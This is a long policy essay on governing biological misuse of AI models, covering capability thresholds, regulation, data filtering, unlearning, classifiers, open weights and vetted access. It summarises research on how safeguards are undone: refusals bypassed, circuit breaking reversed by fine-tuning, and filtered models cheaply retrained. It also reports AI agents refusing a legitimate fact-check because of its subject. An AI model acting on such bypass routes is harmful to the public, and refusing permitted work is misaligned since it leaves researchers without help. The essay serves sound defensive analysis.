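Warning levels are also hard to calibrate. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for tests that would give warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in scale away from danger. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, because it could not confidently predict the margin with its methods, and that it had relied on observation and rough forecasts (Anthropic 2026). A warning level based on measured results would avoid the forecast, but somebody would still have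 to judge how far a saving of ten days is from enabling a weapon.

A developer can also change a threshold. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026 to match more closely the threat it was worried about. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version covers only whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise, and could miss other routes to a new weapon. He expects developers to find a way round a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to act anyway if a model looks dangerous without crossing it. He thinks this flexibility has mostly led to good release decisions so far, but he would like companies to honour a threshold even when doing so seems pointless, because that is the reason for committing in advance.

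Mowshowitz also accepts that nobody will write a strict rule if it can never be relaxed. A workable compromise would let developers change a threshold only between releases and require them to publish how the next model would have done under the old wording. Outsiders could then see whether the change made any difference.

### Who can hold a developer to its threshold?

Until recently only the developer could. Anthropic has given some power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also appoints directors to the company's board. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's regular risk reports and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not request one for the August report, and thinks it should next time.

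The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the protections, which is a good reason for outside checks. A trigger can work perfectly and still fail to protect people if the response does not reach every group of users, so somebody has to check the response as well as the test. To its credit, Anthropic itself disclosed the failure, but a less open company might not have.

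The European Union has the clearest legal powers. Under its AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including biological ones. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and it also informs how the European Commission judges companies that choose another. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

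How well these powers work depends on the information officials have. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds three weaknesses in that information. Companies use different methods, baselines and formats, so officials cannot easily compare their results. Testing focuses more on a model's public version than on versions for trusted users, which often have looser safeguards. Officials also see little of how companies monitor and respond to new biological risks after a model's release.

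GovAI makes nine recommendations. One of its five priorities is that companies match each capability threshold to a named response. Others include reporting uplift in a standard format and testing how well safeguards stand up to misuse. The last is difficult because there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, as GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out.

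The Commission relies only partly on the companies. In February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that the EU's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological tests as part of a consortium that includes GovAI. A regulator with its own test can set its own trigger. Membership in the consortium gives GovAI an interest in more testing, but its criticisms are easy to check against what companies publish.

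Specialised biological tools may fall outside these rules altogether. Tech Policy Press points out that the Act directs its scientific advisers to consider whether a model works with biological sequences, but the official guidelines identify general-purpose models partly by how much computing went into training them. A small, specialised tool can fail to meet that definition however hazardous its designs are. Europe's thresholds are therefore least likely to cover the tools that worry the National Academies and RAND.

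American rules are looser. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anterola and colleagues describe these as risks that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Officials can hold a company to what it publishes, but each company still writes its own thresholds.

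A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But Lawfare reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and that OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare regards the result as a licensing system in practice.

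The US government can evidently stop a release, but it has not told the public what would make it do so. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, and without them outsiders cannot tell whether it contains a biological threshold. Officials may have good security reasons to keep the tests secret, since a detailed description of a dangerous ability could itself be an information hazard. They could still publish how the government would respond to the test results, which office decides, and how long it has to decide.

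In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. Europe has legal powers but no common biological trigger, and the US government has shown that it will act but not on what grounds. A government could begin with the lower thresholds, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording is already close, and require every developer to use the same test, the same minimum response and the same rule for inconclusive results. The biologist and the official could both support that while disagreeing about when any model will need it.

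## What can be built into data and models to prevent misuse?

A capability threshold protects people only if the developer has a safeguard ready when a model reaches it. As a safeguard, developers can limit what a model knows by leaving hazardous data out of its training or trying to remove the knowledge afterwards. They can also leave the knowledge in place and limit what users can get from it, by training the model to refuse certain requests or having a separate program check requests and answers.

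### Leaving hazardous data out of training

A model learns from examples, so a model trained without viruses that infect people should be bad at designing them. For this reason, the developers of Evo 2 excluded from its training data the viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model was poor at predicting the DNA of those viruses, and that its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements.

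Bacteriophages stayed in the training data, so the exclusion did not prevent the phage project. It does hinder vaccine research, because Evo 2 is little help in identifying mutations that might help a virus escape a vaccine. The National Academies committee noted that the main option is to exclude large amounts of data, while the most competitive models use all the data available.

Without a version of Evo 2 trained on the full data, nobody can tell how much the exclusion achieved. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, training models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well on other proteins, and the gap on viral proteins widened as the models grew. From the smallest size to the largest,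 the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered models at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins.

The protection was uneven, though. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost none. A developer who looked only at the average could think a filter covered viruses it barely affected. The team also trained each model only once, and its tests measured prediction rather than the ability to cause harm.

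Filtering text for a general-purpose model is harder because the hazardous documents are scattered among hundreds of millions of others. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter. A program searched each document for terms on a list and cleared more than 90 per cent of the documents. A small AI model then read the rest and decided which to drop. The filter added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. A stricter version dropped every document that the first stage flagged, about 8 per cent of the main training text.

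The filtered models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. The team tested for hazardous knowledge indirectly, using harmless questions about related biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test, where random guessing should score 25, so the team removed questions that models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version that required them to judge each answer separately.

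These were small models by current standards, and O'Brien and colleagues did not try to match the best models of the same size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that filtering very large datasets can be expensive and error-prone, and can lower the quality of the data. A filtered model can also use hazardous information included in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant passage with each question, so a chatbot that can search the web may regain some of what the filter removed. However, a user who can find the passage through a chatbot could often have found it without one, which makes this problem less serious than it seems.

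### Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would like to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished one, which researchers call unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues tested a leading method, circuit breaking, which uses extra training to scramble the model's internal processing of hazardous subjects but not of others.

On ordinary tests, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. But when the team trained the models further on general text unrelated to biology, the circuit-broken models quickly regained the hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models still lacked it. This suggests that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge without erasing it. A hospital that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own records could remove the safeguard without knowing.

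Circuit breaking stopped models from using a hazardous passage supplied with the question, which filtering could not do. The two methods together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone.

Other researchers are trying to confine hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that developers can remove it before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run would then produce two models, a full one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. This approach would suit virologists much better than filtering, which leaves no version with knowledge of viruses.

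### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of requests it should decline until it also declines similar ones. The model keeps its knowledge, so it can still explain to a doctor how a disease spreads. But models often refuse based on the subject of a request more than its purpose, which is why Turner's AI agents would not check the facts in a review of biosecurity tests. Users have also repeatedly got models to answer requests they had been trained to refuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) find in *Beyond the Binary* that techniques for getting round safeguards are developing about as fast as the safeguards.

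A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that reads the request, the answer or both and estimates how likely they are to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the exchange or sends it to a weaker model. The developer can improve the classifier without retraining the main model, and the classifier can still block an answer if a user gets the main model to produce one.

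When harmful requests are rare, a classifier can block many more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose that users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that detects 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the legitimate ones would detect 95 harmful requests and block about 5,000 legitimate ones.

| | Harmful requests | Legitimate requests |
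|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | about 5,000 |
| Allowed | 5 | about 994,900 |

Legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so only about one in 54 requests the classifier blocks is harmful, even though it is right more than 99 per cent of the time. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the share of legitimate requests it blocks would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent, without it missing more harmful ones.

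The false alarms would also fall mainly on a few people. Suppose virologists send 10,000 of the legitimate requests and trigger 4,000 of the 5,000 false alarms, because their ordinary work resembles what the classifier is designed to detect. They would have 40 per cent of their requests blocked, compared with about 0.1 per cent for everybody else. Readers could not see this difference in the overall rate of 0.5 per cent, or in any other average across all users, such as Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5 per cent of sessions for Claude Fable 5. Developers should therefore publish false alarm rates by field. Exempting verified virologists would remove many of these blocks.

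The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. A blocked virologist who gets an answer from a weaker model loses some time, but one who loses their account may lose a project. Since about 98 per cent of the blocked requests in the example are legitimate, a single block can't justify closing an account. A slower second check of blocked requests would help. If it cleared 90 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the harmful requests, about 500 legitimate requests and 85 or 86 harmful ones would stay blocked. Roughly one blocked request in seven would then be harmful, but nine or ten more harmful requests would get through.

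The number of answers a wrongdoer needs also matters. A classifier that misses five harmful requests in a hundred may be inadequate if one answer is enough. If a project needs help dozens of times, the classifier will probably block some of the requests, and a developer who reviews an account's whole history is much more likely to notice the project than one who judges each message alone. The chance of catching the project is still lower than it would be if misses were independent, because whatever hides one request from a classifier may also hide the next.

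Developers can also withhold a model's capabilities in a whole field. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company also said protein design and other research biology were not generally available in its most capable model. Restricting a whole field this way leaves fewer borderline cases for a classifier to judge, but it takes a useful tool away from people designing medicines.

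*From prompts to genomes* (Wicaksono and Parikesit, 2026) recommends that developers of systems that turn written requests into genomes measure false refusals and false acceptances together, on shared sets of test requests. Chatbot developers should do the same, because either figure can look excellent while the other is poor. For example, a classifier that blocks every request has no false acceptances but also refuses every legitimate request.

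### Why downloadable models are different

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Many developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone can then run a copy. Özcan and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall those copies. It also cannot see what people ask them or fix a safeguard that turns out to be faulty.

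A classifier protects a downloaded model only if the person running the model chooses to use it. Trained refusals come with the model, but *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes how a very small amount of further training could undo them, and proposes a sturdier safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues report that in later tests this safeguard also resisted attacks poorly and made the models less fluent. People who mean no harm can weaken safeguards too. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary adaptation of a model damaged its safety training, and standard tests often missed the damage.

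Filtering training data is the measure most likely to last, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of uncovering what it already learned. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as models protected by the other methods tested.

Filtering lasts longer than the alternatives, but an attacker can still undo it. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for an attack on that scale would cost less than $100. In their own protein models, further training restored nearly everything the filter had removed, for under $80 even at the largest size. The cost rose with model size, which is encouraging for very large systems, but most biological tools are small. The estimate leaves out the work of finding suitable data, which is easy for viral proteins because most of the sequences are public, but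 may be much harder for other kinds of data. The team treated its result as an information hazard and did not release its models, data or training code.

So filtering can hinder a beginner who lacks the skill or the data to retrain a model, but it will hardly delay a capable team that has both. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that tests before release need to allow for what a model might gain from additional biological data. A developer could do this by training a copy on the removed data in a secure laboratory and measuring what it can do. If that copy is too dangerous to publish, so is the filtered model, unless the removed data are hard to get.

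Developers can host a model and let people use it over the internet instead of releasing it for download. But hosting requires money and staff for years, and many biological tools come from university laboratories, where the rewards favour publication. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia post by an academic who sits on promotion committees, notes that those committees took years to recognise open software and mostly would not give the same credit for a restricted release.

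### Biosecurity Data Levels

If public data can restore what a filter removed, someone has to control either the models or the data. In February 2026, researchers writing in *Science* proposed controlling a small part of the data through a system called Biosecurity Data Levels. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out the details. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

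| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Registered users, with records of who took what |
| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | People whose identity has been confirmed |
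| 3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | People with approval for a particular use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential human pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | People who have passed screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would send their code to a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data and releases only results that have passed a check. English researchers already study health records this way through OpenSAFELY. For the most hazardous data, a scientist could train a model inside the environment but could not take its weights out.

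The rules would apply only to new data, mainly because nobody can recall data once they are on the open web (Axios, *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). Restricting old files would inconvenience honest scientists and leave every existing copy in place. The rules would therefore do little about the viral sequences that restored the abilities of the filtered protein models. They would do more about measurements that link changes in a virus to how it spreads or evades immunity, because these require expensive laboratory work and many of the datasets most useful for training models don't exist yet.

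Maiwald and colleagues provide some support for this approach. When they removed only certain viral families from a mid-sized model's training data, the model lost ability mainly on those families. The models did not readily generalize from other families to the missing ones, so withholding new data on a dangerous family might keep model ability on that family scarce even if everything else stayed public.

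Developers now make these judgements on their own. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that some developers exclude viral data on their best guess, because they have no expert-backed guidance on which data matter. *Protein Set Transformer*, by contrast, describes a model trained on viruses. Its developers judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2 per cent of the viruses in the training data infect humans. Their judgement may be right, but a small share of a large dataset can still be informative.

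Under the proposal, an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics would write the rules. Before collecting data, the lead scientist would choose a level, and an institutional or regional committee would review that choice by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would examine the most worrying types of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private companies as well as recipients of public grants. If Congress did not act, NIH could begin with rules for the scientists it funds.

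The deadline and the right of appeal are meant to avoid problems seen at the NIH. Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and that scientists find it difficult or impossible to appeal their decisions. They also criticise older policies for asking scientists what results they "reasonably anticipated", because people interpret the phrase differently. Yet their definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase. They expect the Board to replace it with specific viral families, types of data and quantities, and choosing these would be most of the work of defining the levels.

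The levels also depend on Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption that measurements of what viruses do are especially useful to AI models. That may be wrong, since they acknowledge that several models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will survive and multiply. If larger models can learn enough from sequences, restricting the measurements would achieve much less. More than 100 researchers at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar endorsed data controls in general (Axios reports that they endorsed the framework itself), but their endorsement can't settle whether sequences are enough. Researchers could test this by training the same model with and without each type of data.

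Another objection is that access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), also from the University of Virginia, considers how the system would have worked in January 2020. Scientists published the first genome of the new virus on 10 January, and within weeks laboratories were studying how it attached to human cells. Vaccine makers used this research before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this research might have fallen under level 3 or 4. The proposal would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but an expert panel would have had to judge the outbreak significant before anybody knew how far the virus would spread.

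The exemption should therefore be automatic. Restrictions on a virus's data could end as soon as a health agency reported an unexplained cluster of human cases, and the Board would have to act to restore them. False alarms would permanently release some hazardous data. This seems acceptable because a few weeks' delay at the start of a pandemic could lead to many deaths.

Even a well-run American system would have limited reach, because data move easily between countries and a laboratory abroad could publish what an American one had to protect. Trusted research environments powerful enough to train AI models would also be expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared one. Without it, small laboratories would struggle most to comply.

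### Is biology too unpredictable for content checks?

In biological tools, safeguards that inspect content usually check for danger by comparing designs with known pathogens and toxins. Teran, writing for NTI, describes an expert group that wanted future checks to also consider a protein's structure or predicted function. Wicaksono and Parikesit explain why checking similarity alone becomes less useful as designs differ more from anything in nature.

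A sceptic can argue that better checks will not solve this, because nobody can reliably tell from a sequence what an organism will do. Its behaviour also depends on the cells it enters and the defences it meets. Most of the phage team's carefully chosen designs failed. If the designers could not pick out the working viruses, a program that has only the sequence is unlikely to pick out the dangerous ones. Training such a program also requires examples of hazardous functions, including new variants. *Beyond sequence similarity* warns that these data are themselves sensitive and recommends starting with well-known toxins, which the open literature already describes in detail.

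An attacker faces the same uncertainty but can test designs in a laboratory, whereas a content check is limited to the file. The sceptic is therefore right about new genomes, and a developer should not rely on a content check alone to make a genome-design tool safe. The argument is much weaker for chatbots, because a classifier that screens requests for laboratory help has to recognise the subject and apparent purpose, not predict how a virus will behave. Content checks also remain useful for known toxins and pathogens. Where content checks fail, *Know your scientist* proposes adding checks on the person through research institutions.

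Supporters of layered defence accept that every safeguard will miss some attempts at misuse and hope that different safeguards will miss different ones. RAND's August 2026 report, which Owens describes, proposes nine measures that range from protecting data and biological tools to controlling materials and detecting misuse. In a hypothetical example, three safeguards that each stop 70 per cent of attempts would together let through 2.7 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if they failed independently. If all three missed the same attempts, 30 per cent would get through, the same as with one safeguard.

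In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, filtering and circuit breaking covered some of each other's weaknesses, but an attack that combined two approaches defeated them even when they were used together. Adding safeguards can also block more legitimate requests. If each of three safeguards wrongly blocked a different 2 per cent of legitimate requests, 6 per cent would fail.

A developer should therefore choose layers that fail for different reasons. A second classifier trained on the same examples as the first will probably miss many of the same attacks while adding false alarms of its own. Restricting a new dataset adds more protection, because it does not depend on anyone recognising a harmful request.

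## How can vetted scientists get abilities that others are denied?

Exempting verified virologists from a classifier would prevent many false alarms, but someone has to verify them first. Whoever designs a managed access system must decide which tool or function to restrict, who qualifies, who checks applicants, what to log, what ends a user's access and how a refused applicant can appeal. One bad choice can undermine the others. Strict identity checks, for example, achieve little if an approved user can download the model and pass it on.

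### Choosing what to restrict

*Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), from the nonprofit NTI, proposed a written framework for managed access, a platform to run it, and research on who uses these tools and why. That framework, Carter and Butchello's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (January 2026), sorts tools into four levels of risk, drawing on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity specialists.

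Whether a developer can limit an ability to vetted scientists depends first on what users receive. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control of it. Withholding only the weights restricts little unless training is very expensive, because anyone with the code and the training data can rebuild the model. Users of a hosted model receive only its answers.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
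|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, not validated in a laboratory | Identifiable people with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a common gene therapy virus so that existing immunity does not block it | The same people, if they have a reason to use it | Identifiable people with a relevant affiliation |
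| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same people, if a specific project requires it | The same people, if they have a reason to use it |

Hosting lowers the entry requirements by one level because the developer can watch for unusual use and keep the safeguards in place. It can also widen access, since a biologist who has no powerful computer and cannot write code gains little from an open release but can use a hosted tool with a simple interface.

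A tool's level can change after its release. Carter and Butchello would consider a higher level for a model once experiments confirm that its novel designs work, and the phage project produced that kind of evidence for the Evo models. By then anyone could download Evo 2, so a higher level would not have affected the copies already in use. Before releasing a model's weights, a developer should ask what level the model would reach if its most ambitious designs worked.

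### Who qualifies, and who vouches for them?

Under Carter and Butchello's framework, the lightest check confirms an email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. The next adds a video call or an identity document, and evidence that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. The strictest also covers the project, through grant documents or a colleague who knows the plans. A small university group could carry out the lightest check, but would struggle to keep up the other two for years as students and staff came and went.

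In *Know your scientist*, Jonathan Feldman, Tal Feldman and Annie Anton propose giving much of the vetting to the applicant's own institution. The name adapts "know your customer", the rules against money laundering that require banks to verify customers' identities and refuse service to people under sanctions. Banks also monitor transactions and investigate suspicious ones, and they can ask about a payment without first proving that it funds a crime. Similarly, a company that hosts a biological tool could ask why somebody designed a protein without first proving that the protein is dangerous.

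The proposal has three tiers. Suppose a university researcher wants to use a hosted protein-design tool to develop an influenza vaccine.

1. The researcher applies through the university, which confirms their identity, job and purpose and vouches for them. The host keeps a list of institutions whose word it accepts.
2. Software compares each design with known pathogens and looks for hazardous functions. It flags some designs because they resemble influenza proteins. A reviewer sees that this fits the declared purpose and lets the work continue. The same designs from someone who had declared a study of mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer review.
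3. The host examines the account's activity over time for repeated flags or a drift away from the declared purpose. A person, not a program, decides whether to suspend access.

Several details come from banking. Hosts would refuse anyone convicted under biological weapons laws or named on the US government's lists of sanctioned people, terrorist organisations and restricted foreign entities. Riskier tools would require closer checks, as riskier bank customers do. The university would act like a bank's compliance officer. The United States already divides the work this way for the most dangerous pathogens. The government decides which agents to regulate and who may not handle them, and laboratories control day-to-day access.

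Banks have legal duties and regulators who inspect them, whereas Feldman and colleagues designed their system for voluntary adoption, with loss of access as the main penalty. A university also has an interest in its own researchers' success, and may not want to ask awkward questions of a professor who brings in large grants. Feldman and colleagues reply that an institution that repeatedly vouches for problem users could lose access for all its researchers, a penalty that a university would take seriously.

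Such a penalty has to take account of an institution's size. Suppose each user has a one in 1,000 chance of committing a serious violation in a year. A university with 2,000 users then has an 86 per cent chance of at least one violation, while a start-up with five users has a 0.5 per cent chance. Penalties based on the number of violations would punish the university for being large. If they were based on violations per user instead, a single violation would ruin the start-up by giving it a rate of 20 per cent. It would be fairer to judge institutions on whether they noticed the problem, reported it and acted.

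### Records, bans and appeals

A host can log who used a tool and when, what they asked for, and what the tool produced. Some records could also stay with a design after it leaves the tool. Teran describes a project to develop standards for such records, which might help a DNA supplier judge what a customer intends. NTI has since developed a standard meant to give suppliers the intended function of an AI-generated sequence. These records help most with new sequences that match nothing on a list, but they also reveal what a scientist is working on.

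Hosts may hesitate to ban users who can move to a competitor. Feldman and colleagues therefore want hosts to share a list of people and institutions that have lost access, limited to defined categories such as confirmed misrepresentation. One host's mistake could then shut an innocent scientist out of every participating tool. The proposal leaves appeals and deadlines to each host, so the host that made the mistake might also judge the complaint about it.

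Hosts that share a list also need a shared appeals process. At a minimum, a scientist should receive a written reason for being listed and, by a fixed date, a decision on the appeal from someone who had no part in the original decision. Each entry should expire unless a host renews it. A host may have to keep its detection methods secret, but it can still tell the scientist what it believes they did.

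### What AI developers offer scientists now

Anthropic and OpenAI both have programmes for vetted life scientists. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, scientists can use Claude Mythos 5.1 (Claude Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards) through a programme the company developed with the US government. The first participants had enrolled by the model's launch in September 2026. In Fable 5.1, professional life-science requests go to one of Anthropic's Opus models instead. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirms that these include requests about drug development.

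OpenAI provides access to GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for the life sciences, through a separate route from its main models. *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reports that only customers in the United States could apply when the model launched in April 2026. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out the eligibility rules, and OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* describes free use for defensive work.

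| Programme | What approved users get | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos 5.1, with safeguards adapted to professional research | US organisations only at launch, with plans for partners abroad |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's main models for approved biological work | Organisations whose research purpose fits their mission |
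| GPT-Rosalind | A specialised life-science model | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement; laboratories at US universities through a separate plan |
| Rosalind Biodefense Program | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through its programming interface | Researchers, public health teams and others with defensive projects |

Scientists outside these programmes lose substantial abilities. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent and Opus 5 scored 29 per cent. The test is not specific to biology, so it only roughly indicates the difference for a biologist. Anthropic also reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets bound to them in laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction"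 for some people doing beneficial research.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets the most detailed conditions. A customer may use the models only for the work described in its approved application. It must have channels for reporting misconduct, regularly review who has access, name a person responsible for insider threats, and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund "in its sole discretion", and the terms give the customer no right of appeal. A drug company with a security department can meet these conditions easily, but a three-person laboratory would have to make one member responsible for monitoring the other two.

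Neither Anthropic's launch announcement nor OpenAI's terms state how many scientists have applied, how many the company has refused or how long a decision takes. Both companies could publish these figures by country and type of institution without helping an attacker, and outsiders could then see whether the programmes mainly serve large American organisations.

Users of a trusted version tend to be more skilled than the public and face fewer filters, so a stolen login is more valuable. Testing only the public version therefore misses some of a model's danger, and GovAI lists separate evaluation of trusted access among its five priorities for European oversight. Anthropic tested the Mythos 5.1 model for its ability to help create biological weapons. A full evaluation would also have to cover the access programme. For example, testers could apply with false credentials or use an approved account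 for work outside its stated purpose, and record how long the company took to notice.

### What threat should the rules guard against?

In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American nonprofit, Rivera (2025) doubts that managed access suits today's specialised biological tools. Rivera argues that without a clear account of the threat, nobody can say which tools to restrict, who should manage access or who should receive it. Restrictions would also make it harder for scientists to improve one another's tools, and the academic groups that build many of them could not afford to run an access system.

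Rivera's point about the threat is correct and affects every later choice. Checking for an institutional email address may be enough if the main worry is an untrained person acting alone, but it is almost useless against a virologist at a respected institute. Carter and Butchello partly answer Rivera's objection with a table of misuse scenarios for eight types of tool, adapted from the index that RAND helped to produce. The scenarios describe what a tool might help someone do, but not who that person is or what else they would need. A developer who uses the table should add both, because the choice of checks depends on them.

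The objection may also be temporary, since Rivera expects that new tools could soon merit stronger controls. Rivera recommends that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories expand their computing facilities to host high-risk models. Carter and Butchello similarly want funders to offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly, and they would leave the least risky tools open to everyone. The remaining dispute is mostly about general genome and protein models, many of which would fall into level 2. Registering with an email address to use these is a small burden, but somebody has to pay to run the system.

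### Who gets left out?

Most of these systems favour people who already work for a well-known institution. An independent researcher can't apply to OpenAI's biology programme as an individual, because the terms require an organisation. Feldman and colleagues would let a university sponsor outsiders and take responsibility for them, or let small companies pay a third party to vet them. They see little reason to give unaffiliated people unsupervised access to tools that could design a pandemic agent, and they are right about tools that powerful. But they also suggest treating an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. A university may refuse because its lawyers are cautious or nobody has time, so a refusal should not count against the applicant elsewhere.

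This problem is worse for scientists in poorer countries. Feldman and colleagues mention a biosafety committee or US federal funding as possible signs that an institution deserves trust, but many good laboratories abroad have neither. Masisi, Atsama Amougou and colleagues (2026), in *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, describe African systems with few trained inspectors, uneven laboratory accreditation and oversight split among separate authorities. The certification programmes they reviewed cover physical containment and laboratory safety, so even an accredited laboratory would have no certificate for responsible use of AI design tools.

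The developers' rules also make access harder for scientists outside the United States. Anthropic's programme began with American organisations, and OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is only for US universities, so a university team in Cameroon would apparently need a business agreement. This is unfair and also weakens security, because the laboratory that first detects an epidemic may be in a country whose scientists can't quickly get the best tools. Hosts could approve such laboratories before an emergency. Masisi and colleagues suggest using the African Union and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention to develop common rules and share experience. Those bodies might also vouch for laboratories that developers don't know.

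Flexible criteria can help too. One of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted a person to assess each application, because automated checks tend to reject applicants from unfamiliar institutions. But human review is slower and more expensive, and a reviewer who makes exceptions can make mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to let automated checks approve applicants but leave any refusal to a human reviewer.

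Delay matters even to scientists who eventually get access. A doctoral student with six months of funding cannot wait three months for a decision. Hosts could set a decision deadline for each level of access and offer applicants a less hazardous version while they wait.

### Who sees unpublished work?

To get access, scientists have to describe unpublished projects, and the host may then see every design they request. A competitor could learn a lot from the descriptions or the designs. One person told Carter and Butchello that some scientists may be reluctant to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. A platform run by the US government might therefore discourage Americans as well as foreigners.

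Private hosts have their own interests. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) reports that the company has started its own drug discovery work, including programmes for rare forms of muscular dystrophy in children, alongside partnerships with six organisations. Anthropic therefore decides which life scientists may use its best model while beginning to compete with some of them. There is no sign that it has abused this position, but such a firm should keep its drug researchers from seeing access applications and usage logs, and let outsiders hear appeals.

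The companies' power over research is a wider concern. A university cannot easily replace a leading model, and if companies shared an exclusion list, a rejected scientist could not turn to a rival. Companies have always chosen their customers, and a firm that may be blamed for an attack has good reason to refuse risky ones. But a scientist who is denied a grant can usually still use ordinary equipment. As AI models become ordinary equipment, the case for public hosting, or at least for public rules on refusals, grows stronger. Feldman and colleagues suggest that US research agencies could make vetting a condition of grants and that the government could vet users of the riskiest models itself. Either step would make the decisions more accountable, though it would also give officials more influence over who does science.

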